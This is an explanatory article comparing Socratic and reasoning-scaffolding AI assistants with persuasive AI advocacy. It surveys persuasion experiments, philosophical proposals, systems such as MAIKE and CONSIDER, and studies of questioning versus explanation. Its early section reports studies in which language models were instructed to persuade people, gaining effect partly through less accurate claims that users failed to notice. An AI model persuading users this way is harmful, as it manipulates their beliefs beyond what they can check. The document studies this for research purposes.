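# Socratic and reasoning-scaffolding AI assistants as alternatives to AI advocacy

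## AI advocacy and the assistants proposed in its place

A Socratic AI assistant is a chatbot that responds mainly with questions, meant to get the user to state a claim, give reasons for it and test those reasons. A reasoning-scaffolding assistant helps with the steps of the user's thinking, for instance by asking for options or counterexamples, but leaves the user to draw the conclusions. Some researchers and developers recommend these designs as alternatives to AI advocacy, in which an assistant gives reasons chosen to lead the user to a particular conclusion. The idea dates back to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates questions people about their beliefs, but the systems are recent and run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

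### Four replies to one question

Suppose a resident of a large city asks an assistant whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The assistant could reply, "Yes. The charge will speed up the buses and clean the air, and most of the people who pay it can afford to." Even if every claim in this reply is true and its conclusion is right, it is advocacy, because the assistant picked its reasons for their effect on the resident's opinion and left out people the charge could hurt, such as a cleaner who drives in at four in the morning.

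An assistant could instead inform, which means stating facts or answers without trying to lead the user to a view on a contested matter: "London has charged drivers since 2003. Traffic entering the zone fell in the first years." Or it could surface considerations, which means offering facts, reasons or viewpoints that bear on the question without giving a verdict: "Faster buses and cleaner air count in favour. Against that, some shift workers have no alternative to driving, and shops may lose trade. Much depends on how the city spends the money."

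The remaining reply is a pair of questions: "What would the charge have to achieve for you to support it? What result would change your mind?" In this kind of Socratic questioning, the assistant asks a person to state, justify and test their own claims, and does not supply the conclusion.

Real assistants mix these kinds of replies, and the boundaries between them aren't sharp. Listing five considerations on one side and one on the other is advocacy by selection. "Don't you want your children to breathe clean air?" is a leading question because its wording makes one answer much more likely. Some critics go further and argue that even fair questions steer the user.

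Advocacy can involve either rational persuasion or manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases in a way that diminishes a person's autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects the listener as a competent reasoner, although it can still cause harm. On that view, a good argument for the road charge wrongs nobody. An objection to AI advocacy therefore has to show more than that an assistant argues for a position. Most critics point to how well AI now persuades and how little its listeners can check.

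### How well AI persuades

The main evidence comes from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). UK adults rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

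In the preprint of the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. They estimated that a system built for maximal persuasion would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, far less than instructing the model to supply information and evidence. That instruction was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also reduced accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information strategy, compared with 78% under the others.

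The second set compared AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. AI beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Most of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human writing speed and limited its messages to about 50 words. These limits reduced the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

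Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of opinion change.

How worrying this is depends partly on how long the effect lasts. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When participants in the 2026 study were contacted again in September, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore changes little in the long run, but whether repeated conversations add up is untested, and that question matters more because people come back to the same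 assistant every day. The participants were also paid volunteers who stayed in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and the AI was instructed to persuade them, which an ordinary assistant is not.

The importance of sheer information also makes the four reply types harder to tell apart. When an AI follows the information strategy, each sentence looks like an attempt to inform. The reply is advocacy only because the AI selects facts to support a side fixed in advance, and a user who sees one conversation cannot observe that selection.

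Another concern is the number of people an assistant reaches. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, the assistant it develops, that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be wary of promoting its views. Claude may still share them and say that some things are false, so this restriction is much weaker than the Socratic proposal.

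### Five premises

The fullest philosophical statement of that proposal is *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, by the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025). Koralus describes a dilemma for people who face increasingly complex choices. They can go without AI help and lose the ability to act effectively, or accept help that frames their choices for them and lose ownership of their judgements. He proposes an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions of a subject without trying to persuade them of the tutor's own view.

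Put together with the persuasion experiments and with work on learning, the case for assistants that do not argue comes to five premises:

1. AI can move opinions by arguments that users cannot adequately check.
2. Asking leaves the inference to the user.
3. Users who draw the inference themselves judge or learn better.
4. The resulting belief is more their own.
5. The loss of help is worth bearing.

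Not every supporter needs all five. A school that wants pupils to learn algebra does not need the first or the fourth, and someone who worries about elections may care little about the third.

**Premise 1** has the best support so far, because false claims and suspicion were almost uncorrelated. It would be much weaker if users with time and a search engine caught the errors, or if accurate arguments were clearly more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Falsehood does not drive the persuasion, though. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-checking procedure rated 81% of claims accurate, and instructing one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Balance is probably harder to check than accuracy, because a listener who verified all 37 claims in a conversation would still not know what the AI had left out.

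**Premise 2** is an empirical claim about how questions affect people, though it looks almost true by definition. Koralus illustrates it with a stock example from philosophy classes. Someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and then considers a person who reads the correct time from a broken watch. Most people conclude that this person does not know the time, and so revise their definition. Koralus argues that the revision is their own, whether they thought of the question themselves or someone else asked it. He does not claim this for every question. A delivery app's prompt asking whether customers have seen today's most popular restaurants may push those in a hurry into a choice they would reject on reflection.

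A fair test would give similar people different but equally reasonable sequences of questions on the same issue. The premise would gain support if their conclusions depended on the reasons they started with, and would be in doubt if their conclusions depended on which sequence they were given.

**Premise 3** is the easiest to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to an assistant that asks questions or one that gives the solution when asked, then score both groups on problems with known answers. Higher scores in the questioned group would support the premise, and equal or lower scores would count against it. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023), a laboratory study with 80 participants, found that an assistant whose reflection questions drew on expert knowledge guided people through important decisions better than assistants that only asked questions, only gave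 advice or did neither. This early result supports a compromise in which expert knowledge informs the questions, but it doesn't show that withholding knowledge helps.

Premise 4 depends on epistemic autonomy, which means forming beliefs through one's own assessment of reasons. In *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of a person who wants the reasons themselves, not just someone's word that they exist, and who could explain how those reasons bear on the judgement. This does not require working alone. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes two unhealthy characters: the Maverick, who trusts nobody's word and ends up knowing very little, and the Codependent, who hands nearly all of his thinking to others.

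Koralus adds a test of stability. He says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) when it would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions the person considered. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) offers a related standard, that users should reach conclusions they would authentically endorse as their own, and suggests having them rate a conversation only after they have experienced its consequences. The premise therefore gains support if users of a questioning assistant can explain their view, maintain it when asked new questions and still endorse it once they learn how the assistant worked. It fails if people persuaded by an AI's honest arguments pass those tests just as often, which the standard view of rational persuasion gives some reason to expect.

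*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) notes that self-persuasion, a change of belief caused by reasons a person produces themselves, is in theory stronger and more lasting than change caused by hearing other people's arguments. But the theory concerns people who argue against their own position, and in an experiment on that effect, somebody else picks the side they argue for. A lasting belief may therefore still be one that another party chose, even though the participant supplied the reasons, so durability alone doesn't show that the participant chose it.

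**Premise 5** is a value judgement that depends partly on facts about how much time questions take, what mistakes users make without an answer, and how many users give up on the assistant. Argument also does some good that a questioning assistant might not do. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran an experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, and reports that short dialogues with an LLM instructed to debunk the theory reduced belief in it. An assistant that only asked these people to explain themselves might have left the belief unchanged, or helped them defend it. Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and calls them "epistemic cowardice". The premise is more plausible for the road charge, where reasonable people disagree about values, than for a question with a known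 answer and a deadline.

### Three outcomes

Researchers test these premises by measuring judgement, skill or opinion. Judgement is the quality of the user's answer or decision while the assistant is available. Skill is how well the user performs after the assistant is removed, usually on a similar problem that they have to solve alone. Opinion is what the user believes about a contested matter and whether that belief has changed. Unlike the other two, opinion can't be scored against a correct answer.

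People who judge well with help may not judge well without it. A student who copies a correct solution gets full marks and may learn nothing. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general condition, in which users feel they have an answer without having done the work of judging it. Conversely, a student who struggles through a tutor's questions may do worse during the lesson but better in the exam.

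A change of opinion does not imply better judgement. The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which the methods that changed opinions most also made what participants read less accurate. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports that Socratic dialogue with an AI moderated extreme positions on a proposal for gun regulation, but a position is not more likely to be correct just because it is moderate. Conversely, a resident may come to understand the road charge far better and still support it exactly as much as before, and a study that measured only opinion would record no effect.

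Averages can also hide changes of opinion. If ten residents move 20 points towards the charge and ten others move 20 points away from it, the group's average opinion stays the same, although all twenty have changed their minds. And someone who has become better at spotting weak arguments may use that skill only on the other side's arguments. A tutoring trial can therefore support the third premise for algebra without showing how the same questions would affect a voter.

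## How assistants ask questions and scaffold reasoning

Developers call almost any chatbot that asks questions before answering "Socratic". In Plato's dialogues, Socrates uses questions for several purposes, and current systems imitate some of these uses far more closely than others.

### Refutation, perplexity and midwifery

In the *Laches*, Socrates asks the Athenian general Laches what courage is. Laches replies that a courageous man stays at his post and fights. Socrates reminds him of the Spartans at Plataea, who fell back before the Persians and then turned and won. Laches admits that they were courageous too, so his definition fails. He then defines courage as endurance of the soul. But he also believes that courage is always admirable and that foolish endurance is not, so this definition fails too.

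This procedure is the elenchus, or refutation by cross-examination. A person makes a claim (p), the questioner gets them to agree to further claims (q and r), and the two then see that q and r together imply that p is false. This shows only that p, q and r cannot all be true, so Laches could have kept his first definition and denied that the Spartans were courageous. The person answering chooses which claim to give up, which is the best reason for regarding the revised view as their own, although the questioner chooses q and r.

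None of the definitions proposed in the *Laches* survives, and at the end the speakers admit that they do not know what courage is. The Greek word for this acknowledged perplexity is aporia. In *Socratic Method Revisited*, Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani describe it as productive, because people who realise they lack knowledge become open to new insight.

Maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, means drawing out a person's own ideas and testing them. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates, the son of a midwife, says that he has no wisdom of his own and can only help other people give birth to their own ideas. He then examines each idea to see whether it is worth keeping.

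Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani built an open-source chatbot in which specialised AI agents handle these activities, and another agent reads each user reply and chooses the next activity. In their division of work, the AI can produce probing questions, hints and counterexamples, while the user judges whether an inconsistency matters and whether an impasse is genuine or just an AI mistake. A chatbot may, for example, invent a counterexample. Laches did not face this risk because he knew that the battle of Plataea had happened.

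Most current systems borrow the elenchus's questions about evidence and assumptions but rarely try to lead users into a contradiction. They borrow more from maieutics, the practice of helping people draw out their own ideas, and usually add hints. Aporia, or perplexity, is rare, probably because a perplexed student can easily stop using the system. Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani warn that a system that seems only to attack people's beliefs could frustrate them and drive them away.

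Socrates says he does not know what courage is, so he has no answer to withhold. A chatbot that asks a pupil for the next step in an equation can usually produce the whole solution, and the pupil knows this. Withholding the solution therefore needs a justification.

### A Socratic assistant for moral questions

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant for moral reasoning in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They were responding to earlier plans for moral enhancement, which aims to make people morally better through technology. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, which argues for a rival assistant, adopts their classification of those plans. "Exhaustive" systems give people complete moral judgements to follow. "Auxiliary" systems take the user's values as input and recommend actions that fit them.

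Lara and Deckers objected that an exhaustive system would make moral decisions in people's place. They thought auxiliary systems were better but still too passive, because users would not need to understand how a recommendation followed from their values and would have little reason to question the values themselves. Lara and Deckers wanted to improve users' skill, but auxiliary systems would only improve the judgements users made with them. If the machine stopped working, its users might decide no better than they had before.

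With Lara and Deckers's assistant, the user proposes a solution to a moral problem, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. If a woman decided not to tell her elderly father that he has cancer, the assistant might ask what evidence she has that the news would harm him, what she means by "harm", and whether she would accept the same silence about her own diagnosis. These questions test the facts, concepts and logic of her decision. Lara and Deckers also wanted the assistant to check whether a judgement is ethically plausible, advise on carrying out the decision, and warn users when sensors showed they were in a poor state to decide, for example because they had hardly slept.

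*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, a later article by Lara, expanded the plan into a conversational bot called SocrAI. Lara writes that it could count as an artificial moral agent, a machine that can reason about morality without a person guiding it at the time. This conflicts somewhat with the aim of leaving moral reasoning to the user, but it is hard to avoid, because an assistant that cannot tell a good moral argument from a bad one cannot identify which parts of the user's reasoning to question. SocrAI remained a plan. In an interview in the magazine Nautilus, a researcher said that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara.

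Critics have focused on whether such an assistant could be neutral. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that the ethical plausibility check seems to include substantive moral content, even though Lara and Deckers present it as neutral. The assistant they propose could tell users when their conclusion departs widely from common opinion, so that they think again. An assistant with this feature would have prompted an early opponent of slavery to reconsider because few people agreed with him.

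Some of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest have a similar problem. An open question, such as what makes the user think so, doesn't reveal the assistant's view. But they also suggest asking whether users are aware that their assertion has no scientific basis, or that their deduction is invalid. These questions reveal that the assistant has already reached a verdict. The verdict may be correct and useful, but then it would be more honest to state it and give the reason.

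Richter's *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) makes two broader objections to artificial moral advisers, including Socratic ones. First, it argues that their designers have not grounded them in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, and so cannot say what moral expertise is or when an assistant has it. Second, it argues that nobody has shown how these systems could work without influencing users in ways they don't notice. Richter cites studies in which people regarded AI as more trustworthy than human advisers and in which AI subtly changed people's moral judgements.

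The metaethical objection is weaker against an assistant that asks questions than against one that gives advice, because pointing out that two of a person's beliefs conflict does not require a theory of moral truth. The objection about influence is more serious, but the findings Richter cites do not settle it, since questions may not have the same effect as AI advice. He also worries that chatbots flatter their users, when people need resistance to develop critical judgement, but competent Socratic cross-examination would provide that resistance.

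### Scaffolding and fading

Many educational chatbots draw more on the idea of scaffolding than on Plato. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976 in a study of how a tutor helped small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. A scaffold for reasoning can be a question, a checklist, an outline or a hint, as long as it leaves the inference to the user.

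In teaching, fading means gradually removing the scaffolding: the tutor withdraws support as the learner becomes able to do without it. Suppose an assistant helps someone think through local policies such as the road charge. At first it asks what the options are, then who would lose under each, and then what the evidence is. Some weeks later it asks only what the user has left out. Eventually the user asks that question unprompted, and the assistant stops asking it.

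Fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, requires an estimate of what the user can now do alone and a rule for reducing the help. An off switch provides neither, and its use doesn't show whether a student has mastered factoring or is just rushing to finish her homework.

### Explanations as questions, questions about arguments, and missing considerations

Some assistants turn an explanation into a question. Suppose someone says, "Traffic fell after the road charge began, so the charge reduced traffic." A direct assistant might explain that something else, such as a recession, could have caused the fall. A questioning assistant could ask, "If traffic fell after the charge began, does it follow that the charge was the cause?" Danry and colleagues tested this kind of question on people judging flawed statements. The design suits claims that contain an error, because the assistant identifies the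 error before asking and the question has an intended answer. If the assistant is wrong, the user ends up looking for a flaw that isn't there.

Other assistants question the user's own argument, as Socrates does with Laches. They can ask about its weak points without establishing whether its conclusion is true. Lara and Deckers's assistant works this way, as does the writing tutor MAIKE, described in the next part of this section. These assistants have to interpret the argument correctly, and they can only work with what the user brings. For example, someone who has never thought about how a road charge affects shift workers may defend the charge consistently without mentioning them.

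An assistant can fill that gap by supplying missing considerations without giving a verdict. The simplest version is a list of points on each side. CONSIDER, a web prototype from Oxford, is more confrontational. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues designed it for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, on which people's positions are often part of their identity. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), they argue that Socratic moral advisers address a fault within one person's reasoning, such as inconsistency, whereas these disagreements can arise between people whose values are coherent. Asking people more questions about their own view would not introduce them to the other side's.

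A session with CONSIDER has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a set list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the opponent's core values, non-negotiable commitments and main reason for rejecting the user's view.
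4. Another agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions, reflects the user's reasoning back, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Further models analyse the transcript. They show the user where the sides agreed and differed, which moral concerns came up, and how readily the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The designers write the opponent's profile before the argument starts because language models tend to drift towards the user's wording and assumptions. An opponent the model made up during the conversation might concede too much or say the opposite of whatever the user said.

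In its fourth stage, CONSIDER comes close to advocacy because its agent gives reasons for only one side. But its aim differs from that of the persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments, since Hohnen-Ford and colleagues do not count changing users' minds as a success. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, contain part of the truth, or at least help people understand their own position better. The side CONSIDER takes also depends on the user, so supporters and opponents of abortion each hear the case against their own view.

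Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues drew a list of risks from the discussion. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched, or come to prefer arguing with a chatbot to arguing with people. The opposing views might come from a narrow range of moral positions. The summary in the second stage might lead users to gradually adopt the AI's wording of their beliefs in place of their own. Asking them to confirm the summary is only a partial safeguard, since people can approve a fluent paraphrase they would never have written.

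### MAIKE, step by step

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail MAIKE, a system built to help secondary-school students revise short argumentative essays by asking questions about their drafts. Its instructions forbid it to give substantive answers, sample arguments or text for the essay. It runs on Ministral 3 8B, a small model that schools could host themselves. Each task below is a separate call to the model with its own fixed prompt.

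An invented example accompanies the steps. In it, a student named Lena has written: "Our city should charge drivers to enter the centre. A charge will reduce traffic. In London, traffic fell after the charge began."

**Diagnosis.** MAIKE first tags the parts of the essay. A stance is the main position, a claim supports the stance, and a premise supports a claim or an opposing argument. A rebuttal gives reasoning from an opposing or alternative viewpoint. Lena's sentences are a stance, a claim and a premise, in that order. MAIKE then labels each part strong or weak, picks out the two weakest, and notes which kinds of part are missing. Here it might mark the premise as weak, because one city's experience may not apply to another, and note that a rebuttal is missing.

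Three more calls rate the whole essay as weak, fair or strong on the logic of its argument, the effectiveness of its presentation, and its treatment of other positions. Lena's essay would probably do badly on the last. She doesn't see any of the labels or ratings.

**Eight questions.** Four generators then write a pool of eight questions. One works from the weak parts and has to quote the passage it asks about. Each of the others works from one of the essay-level ratings and asks about the essay as a whole. Lena's pool might include these questions:

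- "You write that 'traffic fell after the charge began' in London. What would have to be true of our city for the same to happen here?"
- "How might someone who drives to a night shift reply to your argument?"
- "What happened to traffic in other cities that introduced a charge?"

Another call, which Favero and colleagues name the Judge, selects a question. The first criterion is relevance to a diagnosed weakness, followed by whether the student can answer without doing research, and then by scope, repetition, Socratic form and clarity. The Judge would pass over the question about other cities because Lena would have to look up the figures. Suppose it picks the question about London.

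**Think mode.** Lena answers, "Our city is big too." MAIKE then updates its student model, the notes it keeps throughout the session. These cover what the conversation has dealt with so far, what Lena seems to understand or misunderstand, whether she is ready to move on, and whether she needs support, an explanation of the question or help getting back to the subject. The notes might now include that Lena has compared the cities only by size.

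MAIKE uses these notes to write a one-line strategy, such as "get her to think about what drivers would do instead". It also picks one of six types of question: clarification, assumptions, reasons and evidence, viewpoints, consequences, or whether the original question is the right one to ask. It then drafts three replies. Each must respond to what Lena has just said, use plain language and contain one question. A final call selects a draft and sends it unchanged: "You say that both cities are big. If drivers here stopped driving in, how would they get to work?"

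Lena thinks about this and replies, "By bus, I suppose. But London has the Underground, and our buses stop at eleven." If she had not understood the question, she could have pressed a button for a simpler version that still did not give her an answer.

**Write mode.** Students can move to Write mode when they feel ready, and MAIKE moves them after five turns if they haven't. MAIKE then asks, "Which sentence in your essay does that difference affect?" Lena says it affects her claim, which she rewrites as "A charge will reduce traffic here only if the buses run late enough for people who work at night." MAIKE may suggest that she qualify or connect an idea, but she has to write the words herself. It then takes another question from the pool and returns to Think mode.

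**Reviewing the revision.** Lena can resubmit her essay at any point. MAIKE uses its notes to compare the new version with the old one, so later questions can refer to what she changed. It then diagnoses the revised essay and writes a new pool of questions, which might include what the city should do if it cannot afford late buses.

MAIKE introduced the comparison between the two cities, and Lena supplied the facts about the buses, the inference and the new sentence. If the Judge had chosen the question about the night-shift worker first, Lena might have spent her lesson on fairness and not examined the London premise. MAIKE keeps the unused questions for later rounds, so the Judge's choice matters less, but only for students who keep going.

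If MAIKE told Lena that her premise was weak because cities differ, it would do the critical thinking for her. But because MAIKE hides this diagnosis, she cannot object to it. A student with a good premise may receive a searching question about it and wrongly conclude that the premise is flawed. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that the student model, too, consists of the AI's inferences, which nobody has validated as assessments of a student's knowledge or feelings.

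MAIKE also does not check facts. If Lena had written that London's charge doubled traffic, the system might have asked how she knew, but it would not have corrected her. The ban on giving answers is an instruction too, and the model can fail to follow it. Software checks the format of each output and requests a new one if the format is wrong, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain an answer.

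Favero and colleagues hope that students will eventually ask themselves the questions that MAIKE asks them. The system adapts its help from turn to turn but has no mechanism for gradually withdrawing it. It writes eight new questions after every revision, whether or not the essay has improved, and its model of the student lasts only one session. In a classroom study with 65 students, about 40% improved their essay scores, counting both MAIKE users and those who used a simpler chatbot.

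### Learning modes in commercial chatbots

Organizations offer much looser versions of the idea to far more people. Khan Academy, a US non-profit that publishes free lessons, has a dedicated AI tutor called Khanmigo. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each added a learning mode to its general chatbot, which otherwise answers directly.

Anthropic introduced Learning mode for Claude in April 2025 as part of a package for universities. According to Engadget's *Claude's new Learning mode will prompt students to answer questions*, Claude tries to guide students to a solution instead of giving it to them, and asks questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Anthropic later opened the mode to everyone as an option in a menu of response styles, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

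Anthropic has since decided to remove that menu. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, a help page from mid-2026, explains that Learning continues as a skill, an optional set of instructions for Claude. The company dropped the other default styles that the page names, so it evidently thought Learning worth keeping. But users now have to find it in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation. Students who have never heard of it are unlikely to come across it, and those who want a direct answer can leave it off.

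OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI asks how it can ensure that ChatGPT supports real learning rather than just offering solutions students don't understand. Its team has conceded that people can use the standard version as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Study mode relies on written instructions to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* links to principles from learning research, such as active learning and constructive feedback.

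As of late 2026, ChatGPT's study mode works with every model and on every plan. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it may ask students what they already know, where they got stuck or what they would try next. It also explains ideas in stages, sets quizzes and gives feedback. One prompt OpenAI suggests is for a complete worked example in algebra, followed by a similar problem to try alone. That is a sensible way to teach factoring but not Socratic questioning, because the student sees a full solution before attempting anything.

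Study mode withholds answers less than MAIKE does. OpenAI warns that study mode sometimes gives direct answers, and advises users who don't want them to ask for hints or one question at a time. Students can also ask for harder questions, and ChatGPT may remember their goals and the topics they have studied if its memory is turned on. Any fading of support is largely up to the student, who decides when to ask for less help and when to remove the study icon from the message box.

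When OpenAI launched study mode, it planned to train this behaviour into its main models eventually, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). More than a year later, OpenAI's help page still describes study mode as a setting that users turn on, or that a parent or administrator turns on for them.

Google's equivalent for its Gemini chatbot is Guided Learning. A reviewer for the newsletter Wonder Tools used it to study venture capital and found it an excellent tutor. It answered his questions concisely, quizzed him, and made him flashcards, an infographic and a web page. He says it combines giving information with practice and does not refuse to answer.

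A mode that students can leave with one click will mostly help those who already want to work through the problem. OpenAI lets parents with linked teenage accounts schedule "study hours", when new chats open in study mode, and lets administrators at some universities require the mode for all ordinary chats. Neither setting covers Projects, which are folders of ChatGPT conversations, or GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot. A student whose university requires study mode may still be able to open a Project and ask for the solution.

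## Whether questions improve judgement during a task

People often accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion. If premise 3 is right about judgement, readers whose assistant asks about an argument's flaw should catch more bad arguments than readers whose assistant explains the flaw, at least while they are using the assistant.

### Spotting invalid arguments

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared questions from an AI with explanations from an AI and with no feedback. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the reasons given, whether or not those reasons were true.

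Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces one of the screens. The statement on it is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The three versions looked roughly like this, though the question is shortened from the one on the screen and the explanation is an illustration.

- No feedback: the statement alone.
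- Explanation: "This argument is invalid. The failure of one bill does not show that other government actions would fail."
- Question: "If one British bill did not bring equality of opportunity, does it follow that other government actions cannot?"

Participants were significantly better at recognising flawed statements with the questions than with explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for one item, the argument that violent video games cause aggression because one Counter-Strike player stabbed another. Half of the participants accepted this argument as logically correct. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that every player will be aggressive, 70% spotted the overgeneralisation. These figures come from a magazine's summary of a single example, so they are weak evidence of the average effect.

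The advantage over explanations is more surprising. The AI was always correct, so anyone who accepted its verdicts would have got every answer right. Participants who saw explanations must often have ignored or disbelieved them. On a divisive subject, people may resist being told that an argument for their own side is invalid, and they may resist a question less because it doesn't state a verdict.

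Danry and colleagues claim that questions improved people's judgement of flawed statements. A reader who became more suspicious of every argument would also catch more flawed ones, but would reject more sound ones. Better judgement requires a gain on flawed arguments without a matching loss on sound ones. *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, an MIT Media Lab project page that reports 210 participants, adds that the questions made people want to check more sources. That is a good habit, but general suspicion would also produce it.

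The example also shows that a test of validity does not check whether an argument's premises are true. Britain did not repeal the Equality Bill, which became the Equality Act 2010 and is still in force. The AI's question concerns only what would follow if the bill had failed, so a participant could answer it correctly and still believe that Britain had abolished its equality law.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

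An AI that never errs makes it easier to isolate the effect of the question format, but real assistants sometimes wrongly find flaws in sound arguments. Suppose a user writes, "Every vehicle that enters the centre pays the charge. Delivery vans enter the centre. So delivery vans pay the charge." The conclusion follows, but an assistant that mistakenly sees a gap might ask, "Does it really follow that delivery vans pay?"

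The user might simply answer yes, in which case questions would be safer than explanations because they give the user no verdict to copy. But the user might also abandon a good argument, as a student might when MAIKE questions a sound premise without showing its diagnosis. This risk probably grows with experience, because people who find that an assistant's questions usually lead to real flaws will start to treat every question as a sign of one.

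Danry and colleagues could not observe either reaction, because that would have required an AI that sometimes misdiagnosed the argument and separate results for those cases. Microsoft, which recommends the technique, warns that measures against overreliance on AI can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI-generated research questions did not help people evaluate an LLM's answers, and in one wave of the experiment people did worse with them.

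### Showing people a likely mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of AI mistakes more directly, using an AI that gives explanations instead of asking questions. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities.

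An ordinary explanation recommends pilates and lists everything in its favour. A contrastive explanation also mentions a tempting alternative. The participant learns that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie and that it may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for her flexibility.

The researchers trained one model on laypeople's unaided choices to predict the tempting alternative. A second model, trained on an exercise science expert's rankings, made the recommendation. The system compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 described the differences in prose. The explanation therefore covered only the points a typical person was likely to get wrong.

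The analysis covered 628 people. Each solved five problems alone, then fourteen with one kind of support or none, then five more alone. The percentages below are adjusted for scores on the first five problems.

| Support during the fourteen problems | Correct with that support | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation using a predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
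| Contrastive explanation after the participant's own choice | 57% | 43% |

People judged about equally well with the AI present, whichever explanation they saw. When they later worked alone, they did significantly better if the explanation had anticipated a likely mistake than if it had only praised the right answer. The problems they worked on alone came straight after the others, so nobody knows how long the gain lasts. The gain also varied between people. Those who scored high on a scale of open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

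The contrastive explanation gives the answer, the likely error and the reason for preferring one to the other. A Socratic assistant might instead ask, "What would resistance training do for Natalie's flexibility?" and leave the comparison to the participant. Buçinca and colleagues did not test such a question, so asking might have worked even better. But their result shows that an assistant can improve people's skill without withholding anything. Help may work best when it addresses the user's own probable reasoning, and an explanation can do that as well as a question.

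The simulated AI was right on ten of the fourteen problems. On the other four, participants with AI support got 14% right, compared with 29% for those without it. Participants followed the wrong recommendation 58% of the time, whether the explanation was contrastive or ordinary. This was partly because the researchers made the errors tempting by having the AI recommend the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, alongside an alternative that was also wrong. An assistant that made less plausible mistakes would mislead fewer people, although plausible mistakes are the ones users most need help with.

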